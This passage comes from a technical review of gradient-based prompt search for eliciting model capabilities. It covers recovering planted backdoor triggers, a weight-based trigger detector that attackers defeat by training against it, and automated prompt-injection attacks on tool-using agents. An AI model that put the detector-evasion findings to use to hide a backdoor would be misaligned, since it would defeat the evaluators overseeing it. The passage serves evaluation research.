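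Neither comparison with GCG is quite fair, because the curvature method and the token scan both ranked candidates from a list, while GCG had to build its suffix from the whole vocabulary. In the token scan, the researchers had put the answer on the list themselves. A real evaluator could scan all 100,000 tokens of a typical vocabulary for a one-token trigger, but would have 10 billion candidates for a two-token trigger.

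### Missing a trigger and missing a behaviour

GCG scored 0% at recovering the planted triggers, which is a different task from eliciting the planted behaviour. It did elicit that behaviour, but with other suffixes. Its objective rewarded a suffix for making the model begin a compliant answer, so once a string of gibberish did that, the objective did not favour "pls" over it.

Other work describes the same pattern. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop abstract on the benchmark, warns that searching for backdoors is likely to turn up other inputs that get past a model's refusals. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes a search that found mostly garbled strings with little or no relation in meaning to the planted triggers. On 712 test questions, the strings' success rate fell short of the real triggers' by less than 5%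 on average, and for several models it was higher.

Skapars and colleagues, by contrast, recovered six planted triggers exactly, each in under 1,000 iterations. A likely reason is that SODA searched for inputs that produce specific output text. Far fewer inputs produce one particular passage than produce a general behaviour such as a negative tone.

Whether a search needs to find the trigger or only the behaviour depends on its purpose. Someone investigating whether a model has been tampered with needs the trigger, because it shows when the behaviour will appear in ordinary use. Another input that produces the behaviour might also produce it in a model without a backdoor. Someone evaluating capabilities needs only the behaviour, so a gibberish prefix that makes the model translate new French words is enough.

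The benchmark is only weak evidence that GCG is good at elicitation. Chat models can already write gloomily or comply with a request, so many different inputs probably bring out these behaviours. Far fewer might bring out a skill that a model shows only after a trigger. A known-answer test of elicitation should therefore use such a skill and count any input that brings it out on fresh examples as a success.

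### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers without running the suspect model. In one example, Khilar trained a model to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. But if the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", the model agreed with the user.

The method subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect model's weights. It then calculates how strongly the difference acts in the early layers on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are almost useless, because fine-tuned versions of the same model differ from it in similar ways. The method therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in ordinary fine-tuned models and picks the token that stands out most. In the example, it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

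The top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with fewer than 500 million parameters. The backdoors used only six trigger phrases, each trained more than once, so they are weaker evidence than 14 unrelated successes. The method also recovers only one token of the phrase, so the evaluator has to guess the rest.

The method needs the original model and at least five ordinary fine-tuned versions of it, and Khilar tested it on a single artificial task. It also fails against an attacker who knows how it works. When Khilar trained two backdoored models with a penalty on the quantity the method measures, the method recovered neither trigger, though both backdoors still worked perfectly. It recovered none of 16 triggers when Khilar left the early layers out of the backdoor training and then filled them with harmless changes. Khilar did not run a prompt search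 on the same models, so these results can't be compared directly with GCG's 0%.

In one model, the backdoor had stopped working, but Khilar's method still ranked a token from the trigger first. This is the opposite of GCG's miss, since the method found a trigger that no longer worked. The method has a more basic limit for capability evaluation because it detects what fine-tuning changed. If a model learned French during its original training, there is usually no comparable model without French to subtract.

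### Whether planted cases resemble natural capabilities

A high score on planted cases may make a search look better than it is. Hughes and colleagues call their own backdoors unrealistic, because quick fine-tuning leaves side effects that a real evaluator might notice. A model can also respond to inputs that resemble the planted trigger. In *ToxScreen*, a model trained on names for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97% of the time. Similarly, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), one model's trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter, but the detector also reacted strongly to ordinary talk about Harry Potter and to obsession with other fiction. A search can find such a broad trigger more easily than one that depends on an exact phrase.

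However, planted cases can also be harder than natural ones. To build a backdoor, researchers usually train the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. Password-locked models get similar training, but few developers would deliberately train a model to hide an ordinary skill, such as French, from users without a password. Many ordinary requests probably elicit a natural capability. Natural text was also easier to find in the tests by Skapars and colleagues, where SODA recovered 96% of prompts taken from the kind of children's stories the model was trained on, compared with 79.5% of random prompts.

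Hughes and colleagues argue that a defence that fails on their simple backdoors will probably fail on more sophisticated ones. This is reasonable for backdoors, but it doesn't show that the same search would miss a natural capability. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that a test can be too hard as well as too easy. They found four attacks that failed their test but still broke the defences they targeted.

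The cases that Carlini and colleagues built avoid part of this objection, since nobody trained the answers into GPT-2. But the researchers chose answers for being rare, and could only include ones common enough for brute force to find. If one prompt in a trillion works, brute force would need about a trillion tries, so tests with answers that rare have to use planted ones.

An evaluator can learn more from these tests by varying their difficulty. If a search finds nearly every answer that one prompt in 10,000 produces, but few that one in a million produces, a null result is strong evidence only against capabilities of the more common kind. The tests should use the same model, prompt length and number of steps as the real search, and a similar task. For example, if the model is known to translate Spanish, an evaluator could check that the search finds a prefix that makes it do so before searching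 for one that makes it translate French. Even then, French might be harder to elicit, perhaps because the model saw less of it in training.

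## Local minima, misleading gradients and restarts

When a gradient search misses a prompt that researchers know exists, the reason is often how the loss varies across prompts. The search aims for the prompt with the lowest loss, but at each step it measures the loss only near its current prompt.

### Where a search gets stuck

A surface is convex if a straight line between any two points on it never dips below the surface, as with a bowl. A search that keeps moving downhill on a convex surface reaches the lowest point wherever it starts. The loss surfaces of language models are nonconvex, so they can have many separate valleys. The bottom of a shallow valley is a local minimum, where every small move leads uphill although lower ground exists elsewhere. These surfaces can also have plateaus, where the loss hardly changes and the gradient is too close to zero to give the search a useful direction.

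The smallest possible move in a search over tokens is to swap one token for another. A local minimum is therefore a prompt that no single swap improves, even though a better prompt exists. Suppose an evaluator wants a two-token prompt that activates a feature for hot dogs, the food. With three choices for the first token and two for the second, the losses might be:

| First token | Loss when followed by "fruit" | Loss when followed by "dog" |
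|---|---|---|
| ripe | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| fresh | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| hot | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The feature responds a little to "ripe fruit" because fruit is also food. Changing "ripe" to "hot" raises the loss to 3.0, and changing "fruit" to "dog" raises it to 4.5. Making both changes at once lowers it to 0.5. A search that accepts only improvements stops at "ripe fruit" and never tests "hot dog".

The original GCG accepts a worse prompt when no candidate is better, so it can sometimes leave a local minimum, but it doesn't escape in this example. If it tests every swap, it moves from "ripe fruit" to "fresh fruit", the least bad alternative, and then straight back. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that the original GCG was prone to loops when searching for texts of two to five tokens that get very high or very low scores from a reward model, which is a model that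 rates answers.

Testing pairs of swaps would find "hot dog", but a realistic search has too many pairs to test. A 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 2 million single swaps and 1.9 trillion double swaps. GCG usually tests 512 candidates per step, so testing each single swap once would take about 3,900 steps, nearly eight times as many as a standard run. When the loss stops falling, the search may therefore have reached a local minimum, or it may not have sampled one of the few swaps that would help.

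Gradient search can fall short of the best possible score, though the local minimum it reaches can still be good enough. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) tested GCG on a task where the best possible score was known. For each of 100 ordinary requests, such as "Name two ways to aerate soil", the researchers collected 100 answers from the chat model Vicuna. They then used GCG to search for a prompt that made Vicuna as likely as possible to give those answers. When GCG started from arbitrary tokens, its prompt never scored as well as the original request.

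Melamed and colleagues also had GPT-4 guess each request from the answers, and then started GCG from the guess. For about 90% of the requests, this produced a better prompt than the arbitrary start did. The new prompts still scored worse than the originals, but GPT-4 judged that Vicuna's responses to 71 of the new prompts faithfully answered the original request. An evaluator trying to elicit a capability would count those 71 as successes, so a local minimum is a problem only if its loss is too high for the capability to appear.

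### How much the outcome varies

GCG draws its candidates at random, so two runs from the same prompt can follow different paths. Cardoso and colleagues measured the effect on 50 features, chosen to include many that were hard to activate with GCG. They ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts. The best and worst of the three runs from the same prompt typically differed by 20% of the highest activation that the feature reached on ordinary text.

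One starting prompt was text that a model had generated, and the other was a string of random tokens. In an earlier comparison of six starting prompts, the generated text had been the best and the random tokens the worst. Starting from the generated text led to the higher activation in 62% of cases, so the choice of starting prompt mattered, but the random tokens still often did better.

Cardoso and colleagues penalised gibberish at several strengths and found that the stronger penalties made the search worse. Such penalties might seem likely to smooth the surface, since many of the local minima lie among meaningless strings.

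Running several independent searches in parallel seems more useful. In the same study, GCG with six separate prompts beat Thompson and colleagues' fluency-seeking version on 63% of 486 features. That version also keeps several prompts, but they compete and soon become minor variations of a single prompt. Cardoso and colleagues think this partly explains the result. Their method divides its prompts into groups and, by default, never replaces one group with another.

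### Gradient-chosen and random swaps

GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps, so choosing the swaps at random and leaving everything else the same directly tests how much the gradient helps. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *May I have your Attention?*, on a task where the search had to make a model print a fixed word. They took the setup from tests of models trained to ignore instructions that appear in the data they process.

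The comparison ran a guided and an unguided search on 50 examples. Both searches started from the same random tokens, could change 20 tokens, and had 500 iterations with 512 candidates each. The guided search was ordinary GCG. The unguided search differed only in shortlisting 256 random tokens at each position instead of the 256 with the most promising gradients.

For each example, Pandya and colleagues subtracted the unguided search's lowest loss from the guided search's lowest loss, so a negative difference means that the gradient helped. With one run per example, the differences had a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 8.4. When they averaged five runs per example, the mean was −0.2 and the standard deviation 2.5.

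Results varied greatly between single runs. The loss was the negative logarithm of the target's probability, so a difference of 8.4 means one search made the target about 4,400 times as likely as the other did. Someone who ran each search once on one example could easily have concluded that gradients were essential, or that they were harmful.

The five-run mean of −0.2 has a margin of error of about 0.7 either way, so any real advantage from gradients was small. Gradients also don't seem to have consistently helped on some examples and hurt on others. Such consistent effects would have remained after averaging, but the standard deviation shrank at least as much as it would have if the differences were due only to chance.

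Pandya and colleagues suspect that the usual loss, based on the probability of the target text, gives a poor surface to search. On a version of Mistral-7B, the standard search succeeded on 13 of 40 examples. Using a different objective for the first part of the run raised this to 30, with the same number of tokens, iterations and candidates. The standard search had therefore missed solutions that existed in its search space for at least 17 examples. It also did better with more tokens, succeeding on 28 examples when it could change 35 tokens instead of 20.

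Gradients did no better in a study of AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email and calendars. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) searched for text that would make an agent take an action its user had not requested. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, searches with random swaps succeeded about 33% of the time and searches with gradient-chosen swaps about 25%. With four runs per task, at least one run succeeded on about 67% of tasks with random swaps and on 50% with gradients. This comparison covered only two of the study's four groups of tasks, so the lead for random swaps may be due to chance.

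Hofer and colleagues also tried a method in which a second language model writes a prompt and revises it based on the agent's response. Across all 80 tasks, this method succeeded 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 23% for GCG. But the second model could write whole paragraphs, while GCG could change only 30 tokens, so the two methods searched different spaces.

The gradient's ranking of swaps is somewhat informative. Cardoso and colleagues took prompts from earlier GCG runs and tested swaps from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest. Swaps near the bottom of this shortlist improved the activation nearly as often as swaps near the top, but the biggest improvements were more common near the top. GCG also beat a search without gradients on 56% of the 486 features, doing best on features in the model's early layers. A combination of the two methods beat GCG alone on 70%.

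Gradients helped in the prompt-recovery tests by Skapars and colleagues. Their method, SODA, recovered every two-token prompt within 1,000 steps, whereas 100,000 brute-force tries would cover only 0.004% of the possible two-token prompts.

Gradients helped GCG very little on the same task. It recovered 11.8% of the prompts, but a tenth of the prompts were one token long. Trying each of the 50,257 tokens would have recovered the one-token prompts with about a tenth of GCG's computation.

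A likely reason SODA did so much better than GCG on the same objective is that it follows the gradient in small steps, while GCG uses the gradient to guess the effect of swapping a whole token. Even plain gradient descent on the input vectors recovered 24.6% of the prompts, about twice as many as GCG. However, small steps seem to work only with an informative objective. Here the objective compared the model's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, so a partly correct prompt probably scored better than an entirely wrong one. When the searches could use only the output text, every method did badly, and GCG did slightly better than two methods that follow gradients in small steps.

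How much gradients help therefore depends on the task. Where a random-swap search with the same budget does as well as a gradient search, using gradients doesn't make a null result more trustworthy.

### Gradient masking

Gradients can also be useless because of how a model processes its input. Researchers who study image classifiers call this gradient masking. A classifier with masked gradients can still make mistakes on slightly altered images, but its gradients don't lead a search to those images. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a model's gradients can be missing, too small or too noisy, whether or not its designers intended this.

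One defence they examined compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and a rounded number usually stays the same when the original changes slightly. The loss therefore changes in steps. A gradient measures the slope at a single point, so it is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which larger changes to the image would lower the loss.

Uesato and colleagues got around this by comparing the loss at pairs of nearby points, separated in random directions. When the two points are on different stairs, the difference in loss shows which direction is down. In an evaluation like its designers' own, the JPEG defence had kept 15% accuracy on images altered to cause mistakes, and the new search cut this to 0%. Another defence, PixelDefend, cleaned each image through a long chain of calculations, and the gradient shrank to almost nothing as it passed back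 through them. The same search cut PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to 10%.

"Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks" uses the word *obscurity* for the gap between how vulnerable a model is and how vulnerable it appears under a particular attack. A search for capabilities can leave a similar gap between what a model can do and what the search elicits.

Gradient search can be at least as effective as search without gradients for images. Uesato and colleagues also tested a classifier trained on altered images, a defence that doesn't rely on blocking gradients. Gradient search failed and the search without gradients succeeded on only 0.2% of images. Gradients appear to be a much better guide for changing pixels, which can be adjusted in small steps, than for swapping tokens.

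Some failures come from the search software. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) found that four widely used libraries returned the last image of a run instead of the best one. If a run succeeded at step 40 and then drifted away, the software reported a failure. In the published evaluation of one defence with a very noisy loss surface, this had happened for 23% of the images. When Pintor and colleagues corrected the mistake, ran more steps and smoothed the noise by averaging over many nearby points, the defence's accuracy fell from 67% to 9%.

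A GCG run that returned only its last prompt could produce the same kind of false failure.

Pintor and colleagues also propose a check for runs that stop too early. It measures how much the best loss improved over the last ten steps. If the improvement is at least 1% of the range the loss covered during the run, the search probably needed more time. Researchers had reported 48% accuracy for one defence after testing it with only ten steps, but its accuracy was zero with 100 steps. An evaluator could use this check on a prompt search too, but GCG's loss tends to fall in jumps, so a window of ten steps would often be too short.

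Another of their checks removes the limit on how much the search may change the image. A solution then exists, because the search could turn the image into a picture of something else. If the search still fails, it must be stuck. Six more recent defences had seemed robust, but the search failed this check against each of them on at least two of the ten images Pintor and colleagues tried. They warn that a search can pass all their checks and still miss solutions that a stronger one would find.

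It isn't clear how often language models mask gradients. Masking could explain the results of Pandya and colleagues, since their setup came from tests of specially trained models. But gradients could also be a poor guide to token swaps in any model. Repeating the comparison on the same models before their special training would help to separate the two explanations.

### The mathematics of restarts

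The usual remedy for local minima is to run the search again from somewhere else. Let *p* now stand for the share of starting points from which the search reaches a solution. One run fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *r* independent runs all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*r*</sup>. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*r*</sup>

If 1% of starting points lead to a solution, 20 restarts have only an 18% chance of finding one, and it takes about 300 restarts to raise that chance to 95%. Ben-Tov and Sharif needed about an hour per GCG run, so 300 runs at that rate would occupy a GPU for about twelve and a half days.

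The formula also gives an upper limit on *p* after a series of failures. To find it, set the chance of *r* failures in a row to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*r*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *r* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*r*. If *p* were higher than that, *r* failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, which is what 95% confidence that *p* is below 3/*r* means.

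| Restarts | Chance of success if *p* = 1% | Chance of success if *p* = 10% | Upper limit on *p* if all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 45% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% | 14% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | 1% |

The limits in the table are exact, and the approximation 3/*r* is close to them from about 20 restarts onward. Five failed restarts show very little, because the search could still succeed from nearly half of all starting points.

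The hot dog example has six possible starting prompts. A search that always takes the best available improvement reaches "hot dog" from every prompt except "ripe fruit" and "fresh fruit", so *p* is 4/6, or 67%. Three restarts from randomly chosen prompts would succeed 96% of the time. But if the evaluator started every run from "ripe fruit", *p* would be zero and no number of restarts would help.

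### Whether restarts are independent

The formula assumes that each run is a fresh attempt, which isn't always true. Skapars and colleagues built restarts into SODA. Every 50 steps it clears its running averages of past gradients, and every 1,500 steps it starts again from random values. The share of prompts it recovered fell from 79.5% to 44.2% without these resets. They also recovered some ordinary sentences of up to 17 tokens by running SODA with 100 random seeds.

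But SODA always begins from the same values and makes no random choices before step 1,500. If an evaluator ran it 100 times with different seeds and stopped each run at step 1,000, all 100 runs would be identical. Counting them as independent would give a limit of 3%, but together they would provide no more evidence than one run.

GCG picks candidates at random, so runs from the same starting prompt differ, but they may still explore the same region. Pandya and colleagues recommend starting from random tokens instead of a fixed string. They also suggest changing more than one token per step, which could get the search past a local minimum like "ripe fruit".

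Some tasks are also much harder than others, so an average success rate can make restarts look more effective than they are. In the agent study by Hofer and colleagues, gradient-guided runs succeeded about 25% of the time. If every task had the same 25% chance per run, four runs would have succeeded on 68% of tasks, but they succeeded on about 50%. That is close to the result if each run had a 50% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. The average would still be 25%, but four runs would succeed on 47% of tasks.

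An evaluator who estimates *p* from known-answer tests and puts the average success rate into the formula will overestimate the chance of success whenever the test problems differ in difficulty. It is better to run all the planned restarts on each test problem and count the problems solved by at least one run.

### Longer runs or more of them

With a fixed amount of computation, more restarts mean shorter runs. Hofer and colleagues suggest that diverse restarts may be a better use of computation than working longer on a single prompt. However, in tests by Skapars and colleagues, searches for longer prompts sometimes made no progress for thousands of steps, and cutting those runs short would have made all of them fail.

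Suppose the budget is 10,000 steps and a 500-step run succeeds 5% of the time. With twenty independent runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. Using the same budget for 100 runs of 100 steps raises that chance to 87% if each short run succeeds 2% of the time, but lowers it to 39% if each succeeds only 0.5% of the time. An evaluator can estimate these success rates on problems with known answers before choosing how to divide the budget.

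### When no restart would succeed

The limit of 3/*r* applies to one optimiser with one objective and one way of choosing starting points. It limits *p*, the share of starting points that lead to a solution, not the share of prompts that work. Changing any part of the search can change *p* greatly. On the Mistral model, the search solved 17 more examples from the same starting points when it used another objective.

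*p* can also be zero even when a solution exists. The working prompt may lie in a dip so narrow that no sequence of single swaps leads to it, or the objective may reward something other than the capability. In either case, 10,000 failed restarts would correctly show that *p* is very small, but the model might still have the capability.

An evaluator can allow for this in the estimate. Suppose the capability is as likely to be present as absent. If it is present, suppose there is a 20% chance that this search can't reach it from any starting point and an 80% chance that *p* is 1%. After 20 failed restarts, the probability that the model has the capability falls from 50% to 46%. After 300 it is 19%, and no number of restarts can bring it below about 17%. By then, further restarts would barely change the estimate, and the evaluator would learn more by changing the objective, the optimiser or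 the way of choosing starting points.

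## The gap between continuous vectors and real tokens

An evaluator whose restarts keep failing can also loosen the search by using a soft prompt, which consists of continuous vectors instead of real tokens. This makes the search easier, but finding a soft prompt that elicits a capability doesn't necessarily mean that a prompt of real tokens can elicit it too.

### The logic of relaxation

A relaxation makes a hard optimisation problem easier by dropping a constraint. For example, a haulage firm has to send a whole number of lorries, but the cheapest plan is easier to find if fractions such as 2.4 lorries are allowed. The cheapest plan with fractions costs no more than the cheapest whole-number plan, because every whole-number plan is still available.

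A soft prompt drops the constraint that each vector must belong to a token. Every ten-token prompt enters the model as ten vectors, so the set of all ten-vector prompts includes every ten-token prompt. Therefore

lowest loss with ten vectors ≤ lowest loss with ten tokens

The difference between the two sides is the relaxation gap. It can't be negative as long as both use the same length, position and objective.

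Gumbel-softmax and similar methods restrict each vector to a weighted average of token embeddings. *Beyond Hard Masks* (2026), which applies the same idea to a model that generates text by filling in blanks, describes the set of these averages as the convex hull of the embeddings. The hull contains every token embedding but not every vector, so the lowest loss within it lies between the lowest loss for real tokens and the lowest loss for unrestricted vectors.

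A proof that no ten vectors make a model translate French would also show that no ten-token prompt does. That would be far stronger than any null result from a search over tokens. The haulage firm can get such a proof because its relaxed problem is usually simple enough to solve exactly, but gradient descent on a soft prompt can settle in a local minimum. If it stops at a loss of 3.9, the lowest possible loss is 3.9 or less, so the result doesn't rule out a prompt that works.

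Soft prompts do get stuck in this way. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes soft prompts that help a model find objects in photographs. On pictures of lacrosse, a soft prompt that started from the embedding of a space character scored 24.1 out of 100. One that started from words describing the task scored 6.6, below the model's 14.2 without a soft prompt. These were single runs, but the difference is much larger than the usual variation between runs. An evaluator who tried only the second starting point would have missed vectors that work.

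Proving that no vectors work may rarely be possible anyway. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that GPT-style transformers can almost always produce any given output from some real-valued input. The proof doesn't show that anyone could find that input. It also lets the whole input vary, so it doesn't directly cover a fixed prefix that has to work for many French words.

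### What a success with vectors shows

A soft prompt that works doesn't show that any text prompt would work, because even the best tokens may have a much higher loss than the soft prompt. The same is true of the optimised images in the Vicuna tests.

The vectors may also supply the answer themselves. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) trained single vectors that each made Llama-3.1-8B reproduce a book passage word for word, with passages averaging about 1,438 tokens. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) reports that one vector can also hold nearly 800 random tokens. The model might have known something about the books, but no model could have learned the random tokens beforehand.

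Tarasov and colleagues also found that a model with one of these vectors in its input lost almost all of its ability to write answers to ordinary test questions. The vector seems to produce the target text by overriding the model's normal processing rather than by bringing out a skill.

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes measuring how far a model is from a behaviour by the smallest number of vectors that brings the loss below a chosen threshold. For example, a model with 70 million parameters needed only four vectors to repeat a single token with almost no loss. Nordby suggests that if no number of vectors is enough, the model may not support the behaviour through its input. However, Nordby acknowledges that the measurement depends on the optimiser. A poor search makes a behaviour look further away than it is, so the measured distance is an upper limit on the true one.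 The distance is also counted in vectors, and the same behaviour might need many more tokens, or be impossible to reach with tokens.

### A rounding example on a line

The obvious way to turn a soft prompt into text is to replace each vector with the nearest token. Suppose embeddings have one dimension, the vocabulary has three tokens, at 0, 0.6 and 1, and the prompt is one token long. Suppose also that the model does the task whenever the loss is below 1.

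| Position | Token there? | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 3.0 |
| 0.45 | No | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 2.0 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.5 |

Gradient descent starting at 0 stops at 0.45, where the loss is lowest. The nearest token is at 0.6, with a loss of 2.0, so the rounded prompt fails. The token at 1 would have worked, but this procedure never tests it.

Rounding raised the loss by 1.9, from 0.1 to 2.0. The relaxation gap accounts for 0.4 of that, because the best token has a loss of 0.5. The other 1.5 comes from picking the wrong token. If the vocabulary had no token at 1, the gap would be 1.9 and no prompt would work, but the descent and the rounding would go as before. The evaluator therefore can't tell from the failed prompt which of these two vocabularies the model has.

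### Rounding in real models

The token nearest to a continuous vector is often far from it. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) reports measurements for a speech adapter, a network that converts recorded speech into input vectors for a language model. The measurements use cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A typical token had a similarity of 0.55 to 0.63 with its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary, while the adapter's vectors had a similarity of 0.11 to 0.14 with theirs.

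Rounding can also return the prompt the search started from. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained soft prompts of 256 vectors to make a model behave like a further-trained version of itself. In the six models they examined, 84% to 100% of the vectors were still closest to their starting token, even though the vectors had moved a long way in five of those models.

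One of these soft prompts closed 86.8% of the gap between a model's next-token predictions on mathematics problems and those of the further-trained version. It worked mainly by making the model check its intermediate results. Written instructions to check its work closed at most 2.1% of the same gap. That difference might mean the relaxation gap is very large, but Zhang and colleagues tried only a few instructions and did not search for better ones.

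In the object-finding tests, rounding each vector to its nearest token kept about a third of the improvement on six of eight datasets. On the other two, the rounded prompt did worse than no prompt.

A small arithmetic experiment in the same paper shows that a text prompt can work even when rounding a soft prompt to real tokens fails. Four soft prompts of ten vectors each got a model to add or multiply the numbers in a list without any written instruction, and the model gave the exact answer 86% to 100% of the time. All 40 vectors had the same nearest token, a rare musical symbol. Rounding would therefore turn the addition and multiplication prompts into the same useless string, even though a few ordinary words are enough to request either operation. When the vectors came before a list of numbers, as in training, the model could often name the operation in plain English.

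### Soft and discrete suffixes compared

In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) ran both kinds of search on a harmless task, making a model answer English questions in German. Akar started with a steering vector that has this effect when added to the model's activations, then searched for a 20-token suffix to the question that would produce the same activations without the vector. The discrete search was GCG with a new objective, run for 250 steps. The soft search adjusted 20 free vectors for 150 steps. Akar ran each search separately on each of 30 questions and counted the answers in German.

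| Strength of the steering vector | Model | Soft suffix | Discrete suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemma-2-2B | 96.67% | 53.33% |
| 1 | Qwen3-1.7B | 93.33% | 80.00% |
| 2 | Gemma-2-2B | 93.33% | 86.67% |
| 2 | Qwen3-1.7B | 70.00% | 96.67% |

At strength 1, the soft suffixes did much better than those GCG found. Akar attributes the difference to the restriction to real tokens. But GCG might also have missed real-token suffixes that work, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations. Rounding the soft suffixes to real tokens produced no German answers, but this doesn't settle the question either because, as in the example of the line, rounding could fail whether or not there is a good token elsewhere.

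The results at strength 2 suggest that most of the German answers were missing because the search failed. GCG failed on only 4 of the 30 questions for Gemma at strength 2, compared with 14 at strength 1, so at least 10 of those 14 questions have a 20-token suffix that produces a German answer. By the same reasoning, such a suffix exists for at least five of the six questions on which GCG failed for Qwen. In another experiment, Akar searched for one suffix to use on every question and had GPT-5.5 rewrite it as readable text halfway through the search. The final suffix made Gemma answer 29 of 30 new questions in German, which matched the best result from the soft suffixes.

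The rule that vectors can't do worse than tokens applies only to the loss, which here measured how closely a suffix reproduced the steered activations. Soft suffixes could therefore give worse answers than token suffixes, as they did for Qwen at strength 2. Many of the soft suffixes led to empty answers, and Akar suspects the steering vector was too strong. If so, matching the steered activations more closely would make the answers worse.

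### Telling the two explanations apart

A single working prompt made of real tokens, from any source, shows that the search was at fault. To find one, the evaluator can write prompts by hand, run the search for longer or give it a different objective. Variation between repeated runs is also a sign of a weak search, since what real tokens can achieve doesn't change from run to run. Running Gemma at higher numerical precision raised the discrete success rate at strength 1 from 53.33% to 70.00%, a difference that Akar considers within the normal variation between runs.

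Showing that the tokens caused the failure is harder. The evaluator can test the whole vocabulary for a one-token suffix, and a known-answer test can help with longer suffixes. In this test, the evaluator picks a real 20-token suffix, records the activations it produces and checks whether the search can match them. If the search usually succeeds on such targets but fails on the steered activations, the tokens are the more likely cause.

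Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, ran a check of this kind on three small models. Their method recovers a prompt from its activations one position at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token. Because it had tried every possible first token, it can't have missed a match.

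They also proved that, almost surely, no prompt of any length reproduces steered activations exactly. Prompts are sequences of tokens, so the activations they can produce are separate points in a continuous space, and a steered activation has essentially no chance of matching one. The proof doesn't establish how close a prompt can get. A close match may be enough for an evaluator who only wants German answers, as Akar's discrete suffixes show.

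### Keeping the search close to real text

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) presents a method called PEZ that rounds vectors to real tokens during the search instead of at the end. PEZ stores a continuous vector for each position. At every step, it rounds these vectors to their nearest tokens, calculates the gradient for the resulting prompt, and uses that gradient to update the unrounded vectors.

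However, PEZ can cycle between tokens. On the line, a free vector that starts at 0 rounds to the token at 0, and the slope there pushes it right. Once it passes 0.3, it rounds to the token at 0.6. If the loss is rising there, the slope pushes the vector back left. The search then alternates between these two bad tokens, and it reaches the good one only if a large step carries the vector past 0.8.

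Sharpening the distribution gradually, as Gumbel-softmax does, avoids a sudden jump at the end, but the search can still settle on the wrong token. A mixture of 55% of the token at 0 and 45% of the token at 1 also gives 0.45, where the loss is 0.1. Sharpening that mixture as it stands would select the token at 0, which has the highest loss of the three.

Correcting a token choice late in the search is difficult because the weights barely respond to the scores at low temperatures. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, ignoring the noise. At a temperature of 1, raising the lower score by 0.1 adds about 2 percentage points to that token's weight. At a temperature of 0.1, it adds less than 0.01 percentage points. The noise sometimes gives the lower-scoring token the largest weight, but it also makes the gradients erratic. Lowering the temperature more slowly gives the search longer to find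 a good token but takes more steps.

GCG computes the exact loss for each swap it tests, so any successful prompt it finds is one that someone could type. But it can leave a good swap off its shortlist because it estimates that swap's loss poorly. If the current token is the one at 0.6 and the slope there is 3, the estimated loss is 0.2 for the token at 0 and 3.2 for the token at 1. The true losses are 3.0 and 0.5. If the shortlist had room for only one token, GCG would test the token at 0 and miss the better one at 1. A longer shortlist would fix this example, but a realistic search can't test every swap.

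These remedies can all fail on the same problem. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) describes vectors that make an image generator produce nearly the same picture every time. Rounding the vectors to real tokens greatly weakened the effect, and discrete searches with PEZ and GCG did no better. According to the paper, the vectors work only within very narrow regions, which rounding misses. Yet real tokens can produce this kind of behaviour. Some ordinary text prompts also make these generators repeat a picture, because the models learned that response in training, but none of the three methods found such a prompt.

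## Searching activations instead of prompts

An evaluator can also leave the prompt unchanged and search for a steering vector to add to the model's activations partway through its layers. This vector doesn't need to be turned into text, so the search avoids the rounding step that ruins many soft prompts.

However, adding one steering vector to the activations generally can't reproduce the effect of ten extra tokens, whereas a soft prompt of ten free vectors can imitate any ten tokens. A prompt might therefore elicit a capability that no steering vector can, so even a perfect search for steering vectors could miss it.

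### Aiming at a known answer

Suppose the evaluator wants a vector that makes a model translate French words. The evaluator first chooses a layer and the token positions to change, such as layer 10 and every token in the user's message. The model processes "chien" normally up to that layer. If **h**<sub>*t*</sub> is the activation at position *t*, the software replaces it with

**h**<sub>*t*</sub> + **δ**

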